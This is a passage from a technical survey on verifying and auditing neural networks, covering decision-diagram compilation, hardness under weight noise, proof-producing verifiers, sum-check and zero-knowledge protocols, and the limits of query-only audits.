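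The diagrams can grow very quickly when the program combines them. For ten units that each read all 256 inputs, a combined diagram may have to track ten counts at once, with up to 257¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible combinations. Many combinations may be equivalent and can share a node, but this depends on the network, and some networks have no small diagram.

Shi, Shih and colleagues, who converted perceptrons into OBDDs, also compiled binarised networks for recognising handwritten digits. Two of the networks were highly accurate, but one was much more robust, as measured by the number of pixels that have to change to reverse the answer, averaged over all possible images. This average can be computed exactly from a diagram, while a verifier checks only one region at a time.

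Weight precision severely limits this method, as the same group's experiments with rounded perceptrons showed. Compilation is therefore realistic for small networks with low-precision weights, but it is not a general replacement for a verifier.

### Hard cases and random noise

A network built from a hardness proof is not necessarily hard to verify. The competition included 100 networks that encode random SAT formulas with three literals per clause, using one hidden layer as in Sälzer and Lange's reduction. The formulas had between 2 and 100 variables, and half of them were satisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments. Modern SAT solvers also handle formulas of this size easily, so the result is weak evidence about how verifiers would perform on much larger ones.

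If hard networks depend on exact coincidences between their weights, which training would almost never produce, then a little random noise in the weights should make verification easy. The two-unit subset-sum network behaves this way. When its 60-bit weights are scaled down to at most 1, the difference between hitting the target and missing it by one is about 2⁻⁶⁰, and even slight noise hides it.

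*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks that an adversary chooses and that are then perturbed by independent Gaussian noise in every weight and bias. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The paper proves that no verifier that is always correct can have polynomial expected running time for every such network, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most theorists believe that BPP does not contain NP. The result already holds for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit has at most three inputs.

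The proof relies on the fact that, for SAT with three literals per clause, it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula into a network with four hidden units per clause, plus one auxiliary unit. The network's highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't raise this maximum, because rounding each one to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

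For a formula with 960 clauses, the highest output is 320 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 288 if it belongs to the other group. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 304, so noise changes the answer only if it shifts the output by at least 16. Soltanalian shows that the average shift is at most about 14 and that the probability of a shift of 16 or more is at most e⁻¹²⁰. Both the gap and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for formulas of any size.

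If the two groups differed by only one clause, the gap would stay constant while the total effect of the noise grew. In Soltanalian's calculations for this case, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee holds half the time fell from about 0.0012 for a small network to 0.0000085 for one 128 times as large. With a proportional gap, that level stayed close to 0.0011.

The theorem rules out noise as a general explanation for the verifiers' success, but it still concerns networks that an adversary designs. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks, and that training may create margins or other structure that a verifier can use.

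## How an auditor can check an answer without recomputing it

The company that runs a model often has far more computing power than the people it makes decisions about, so Barceló and colleagues suggest that the company do the hard search and the auditor only check the result. How easy the check is depends on the question's complexity class and on whether the answer is yes or no.

### Answers with a short certificate

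If the answer to a question in NP is "yes", the company only has to send a short certificate, such as two applicants who reveal a bias. The auditor checks the certificate by running the network on both applicants.

A "no" is a co-NP answer and, unless NP = co-NP, no type of certificate for a "no" is short for every network. The same is true of perceptrons when the question is computationally hard, for example when a bank claims that its new scorecard never disagrees with the old one.

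Some answers need both kinds of evidence. If the bank names five facts about an applicant that guaranteed the rejection, an auditor can confirm this for a perceptron or an FBDD with one completion check. For a ReLU network, the bank also has to prove that all completions get the same answer.

### What a verifier's proof contains

A complete verifier can record its reasoning when it finds no counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to the verifier Marabou. They illustrate it with a network that has one input x₁ between 2 and 3, another input x₂ between −1 and 1, and two units in a row:

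f₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), y = relu(−2f₁).

The company wants to prove that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof splits into three cases:

- **The first unit is inactive.** Then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so the difference is at least 1.
- **The first unit is active and the second inactive.** Then y is 0, which is less than 0.25.
- **Both units are active.** Then the second unit's weighted sum is at least 0. But it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

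In each case the network is linear, so the contradiction follows from adding up multiples of linear equations. The proof only has to list the multipliers. In the last case, let b₁ and b₂ be the weighted sums of the two units. The equations are

x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, b₁ − f₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0.

Multiplied by −2, −2 and 1, the equations add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Since x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0, the left side is at most −2, so it cannot be 0. By *Farkas' lemma*, suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and bounds has no solution. The auditor does the additions for each case and checks that the cases cover every possibility.

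*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction among linear constraints in d dimensions can be shown with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, so the proof of each case is short. The full proof can still be long because the number of cases can double with every unit that the verifier splits on.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured how long the proofs are in practice. Marabou also stores a list of multipliers for many of the bounds it derives along the way, and the final contradictions often don't use these bounds. Removing the unused ones made the proofs much shorter. The averages are:

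| Networks | Lists of multipliers per proof | After removing unused ones | Time to verify | Time to check the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 15 s | 1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,583 s | 266 s |

The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 hidden units. Each list has about 600 entries, so an average proof for them originally contained up to 180 million numbers, many of them zero. On 57 of the 180 queries about these networks, Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory while recording the proof. For the digit networks, checking the original proofs took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds it took to find them. A proof therefore doesn't always save the auditor work, but it removes the need to trust the verifier.

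Another way to shorten proofs is to leave out the multipliers. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a format that lists only which units are active or inactive in each case. The auditor must solve an optimization problem for each case, but the same checker works for several verifiers. Proofs from α,β-CROWN had 230 cases on average, and the longest proofs in the study had more than 10,000. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, verification and checking both succeeded on 363 of 400 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker.

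Checking proofs also reveals rounding errors. In the 2022 experiments, 113 proofs had 1.46 million cases in total, and the check failed for 77. A slower solver that uses exact arithmetic then showed that Marabou had been right in all 77, although its multipliers were wrong. The checker could have bugs too, but it is a much simpler program than a verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a checker in a language with a built-in theorem prover so that they could prove it correct.

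### Interactive proofs

An auditor who accepts a tiny risk of error can avoid exponentially long proofs by asking the company questions. In an *interactive proof*, the auditor sends random challenges and checks the replies in polynomial time. The company can always convince the auditor of a true statement, but the auditor will almost certainly reject a false one, whatever the company replies.

The *sum-check protocol* does this for counting. Suppose the model accepts when (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬r is true, and the company says that it accepts three of the eight instances. The auditor first turns the formula into a polynomial, replacing "a and b" by ab, "a or b" by a + b − ab, and "not a" by 1 − a:

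g(p, q, r) = (p + q − pq)(1 − r).

This agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, so the number of accepted instances is the sum of g over all eight instances. The protocol also evaluates g at other numbers to catch false counts. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101.

In the first round, the company sums g over both values of q and r but leaves p as a variable, which gives the polynomial p + 1. The auditor checks that its values at p = 0 and p = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the stated count of 3. The auditor then picks a random number for p, say 3, where the polynomial has the value 4. The company now has to show that g(3, q, r) sums to 4 over both values of q and r, and the next round does the same for q.

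Now suppose the company says that the model accepts *four* instances. The polynomial p + 1 would fail the first check, so the company has to send a different one, such as 2p + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. Here are both versions with the same random numbers:

| Round | Random number | Honest polynomial | Its value | False polynomial | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 3 | p + 1 | 4 | 2p + 1 | 7 |
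| 2 | q = 5 | 3 − 2q | −7 | q + 3 | 8 |
| 3 | r = 2 | 7r − 7 | 7 | 8 − 8r | −8 |

Each false polynomial passes the check in its round because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous false value. But at the end, the auditor computes g(3, 5, 2) directly and gets (3 + 5 − 15)(1 − 2) = 7, which matches the honest value but not the false one.

The company can get away with this only by luck, because two different polynomials of degree 1 have the same value for at most one of the 101 possible numbers. If the auditor had picked p = 0 in the first round, both polynomials would have had the value 1, and the company could have answered honestly from then on. But the company has to send each polynomial before it knows the random number, so its chance of success over three rounds is at most 3/101. In general, the chance is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by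 the size of the prime (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). With a 128-bit prime, the chance in this example would be below 10⁻³⁷.

For n variables, the auditor checks n short polynomials and evaluates g once, instead of trying 2ⁿ instances. A ReLU network on binary inputs can also be written as a formula, with an extra variable for each intermediate bit of the computation. Each accepted instance fixes all the extra variables, so the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment per accepted instance. If the company proves that the count is 0, it proves that the network accepts nobody. The prime has to be larger than the highest possible count, because if the prime were 101, for example, a count of 101 would look like 0.

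In the same scheme, "for all x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the "or" of the two values. Each quantifier can double the degree in the other variables, so the protocol has extra rounds that reduce the exponents, using the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs of this kind. A company can therefore prove its answer to any FOIL query of polynomial length, even if the query alternates quantifiers many times. The theorem also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has such a proof.

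The company still has to do the hard computation. In the simplest version of the protocol, it adds up exponentially many values even when a good solver could answer the query in seconds. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work for solvers based on OBDDs. The diagrams such a solver builds anyway contain almost everything the company needs for its replies, so the proof multiplies the solver's work by only a constant factor. On standard quantified Boolean formulas, the auditor's computing time was negligible and the probability of error was at most 10⁻¹⁰. For comparison, the paper notes that ordinary proofs for difficult SAT problems can take up petabytes. The method is only practical when the diagrams stay small, which is not the case for every network.

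### Proofs that hide the weights

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the auditor evaluates the polynomial, which requires knowing the model. Companies often treat the weights as a trade secret, and weights can leak information about the training data. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a piece of data that doesn't reveal them but prevents the company from changing them later. The company then proves statements about those weights.

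An early system, *FairProof* (2024), gives each individual a certificate of how fairly the model treats inputs like theirs. It goes through the network's patterns of active and inactive units, so the work grows exponentially and the system can handle networks of only about 100 parameters.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves local robustness for much larger networks. The company computes linear bounds for every unit with CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, and then proves in zero knowledge that the bounds are correct. Checking a bound is easier than finding it. For a sigmoid unit, the company has to prove that a straight line stays above the curve throughout an interval. The gap between them is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line. Because the sigmoid is S-shaped, it has any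 given slope at no more than two points, so the company needs to check at most four points.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Time for CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, 128 hidden units | 20–23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| Digit classifier, 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| The same size with sigmoid units | 327 s | 14 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |

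On the larger networks, checking the proof takes 20 to 50 times as long as running CROWN, so an auditor who had the weights could repeat the computation faster. The benefit of these proofs is that they can keep the weights secret, but the timings come from a version of the software whose components do not yet hide them. Zhong and colleagues estimate that full zero knowledge would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

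PANDA computes bounds without splitting into cases, so it fails to prove some true statements and cannot show that a statement is false. It also proves robustness for a rounded version of the network. In the tests, rounding never changed whether a property could be proved, but this is not guaranteed in general. The number and size of the layers are public, although a company could disguise them by adding dummy units.

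Larger models can be checked if the question is less exact. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves a fairness bound for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, using the weights and some summary information about the inputs. The bound describes the model's overall fairness, not whether any particular applicant would get a different answer if their marital status changed.

### Auditors who can only submit inputs

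Many auditors have neither the model's weights nor a proof, and can only submit applications and see the decisions. To confirm that a model with n binary features rejects every application, such an auditor may need to make all 2ⁿ possible queries.

Suppose the model rejects every instance, and the auditor stops after fewer than 2ⁿ different queries. Then the auditor has not tried some instance z. A model that accepts only z would have given the same answers, so the auditor cannot tell which model is in use. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is "reject". By the same argument, checking a group with m open features requires 2ᵐ queries.

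This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. A faster algorithm wouldn't help, because the auditor lacks information rather than computing time.

Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either. A perceptron can accept z and reject every other input if each feature has weight 1 where z is 1 and −1 where z is 0, and the threshold is the number of 1s in z. A decision tree can do the same with n tests. With 60 features, an auditor who can read the perceptron's weights needs one sum to tell whether it accepts any input, while an auditor who can only submit inputs needs about 10¹⁸ queries.

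Random queries can still find common problems. If a model accepts at least 1% of a group, 300 random queries from that group have a 95% chance of including an accepted member.

It is also hard to know whether the model in a proof is the one the company uses. A bank could prove that its committed network is unbiased and then decide real applications with a different one. An auditor could compare the bank's decisions with the committed network's, but if the two differ on only one instance, the auditor may need all 2ⁿ queries to notice, as in the argument about the untried instance.

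The bank can close this gap by proving, for every decision, that the committed weights produced it. According to Zhong and colleagues, much of the research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning deals with proofs of this kind. *FairProof* ties each certificate to the committed weights and the decision, since checking a certificate requires the commitment, the person's data and the model's decision. Applicants can then compare commitments to check that the bank used the same model for all of them.
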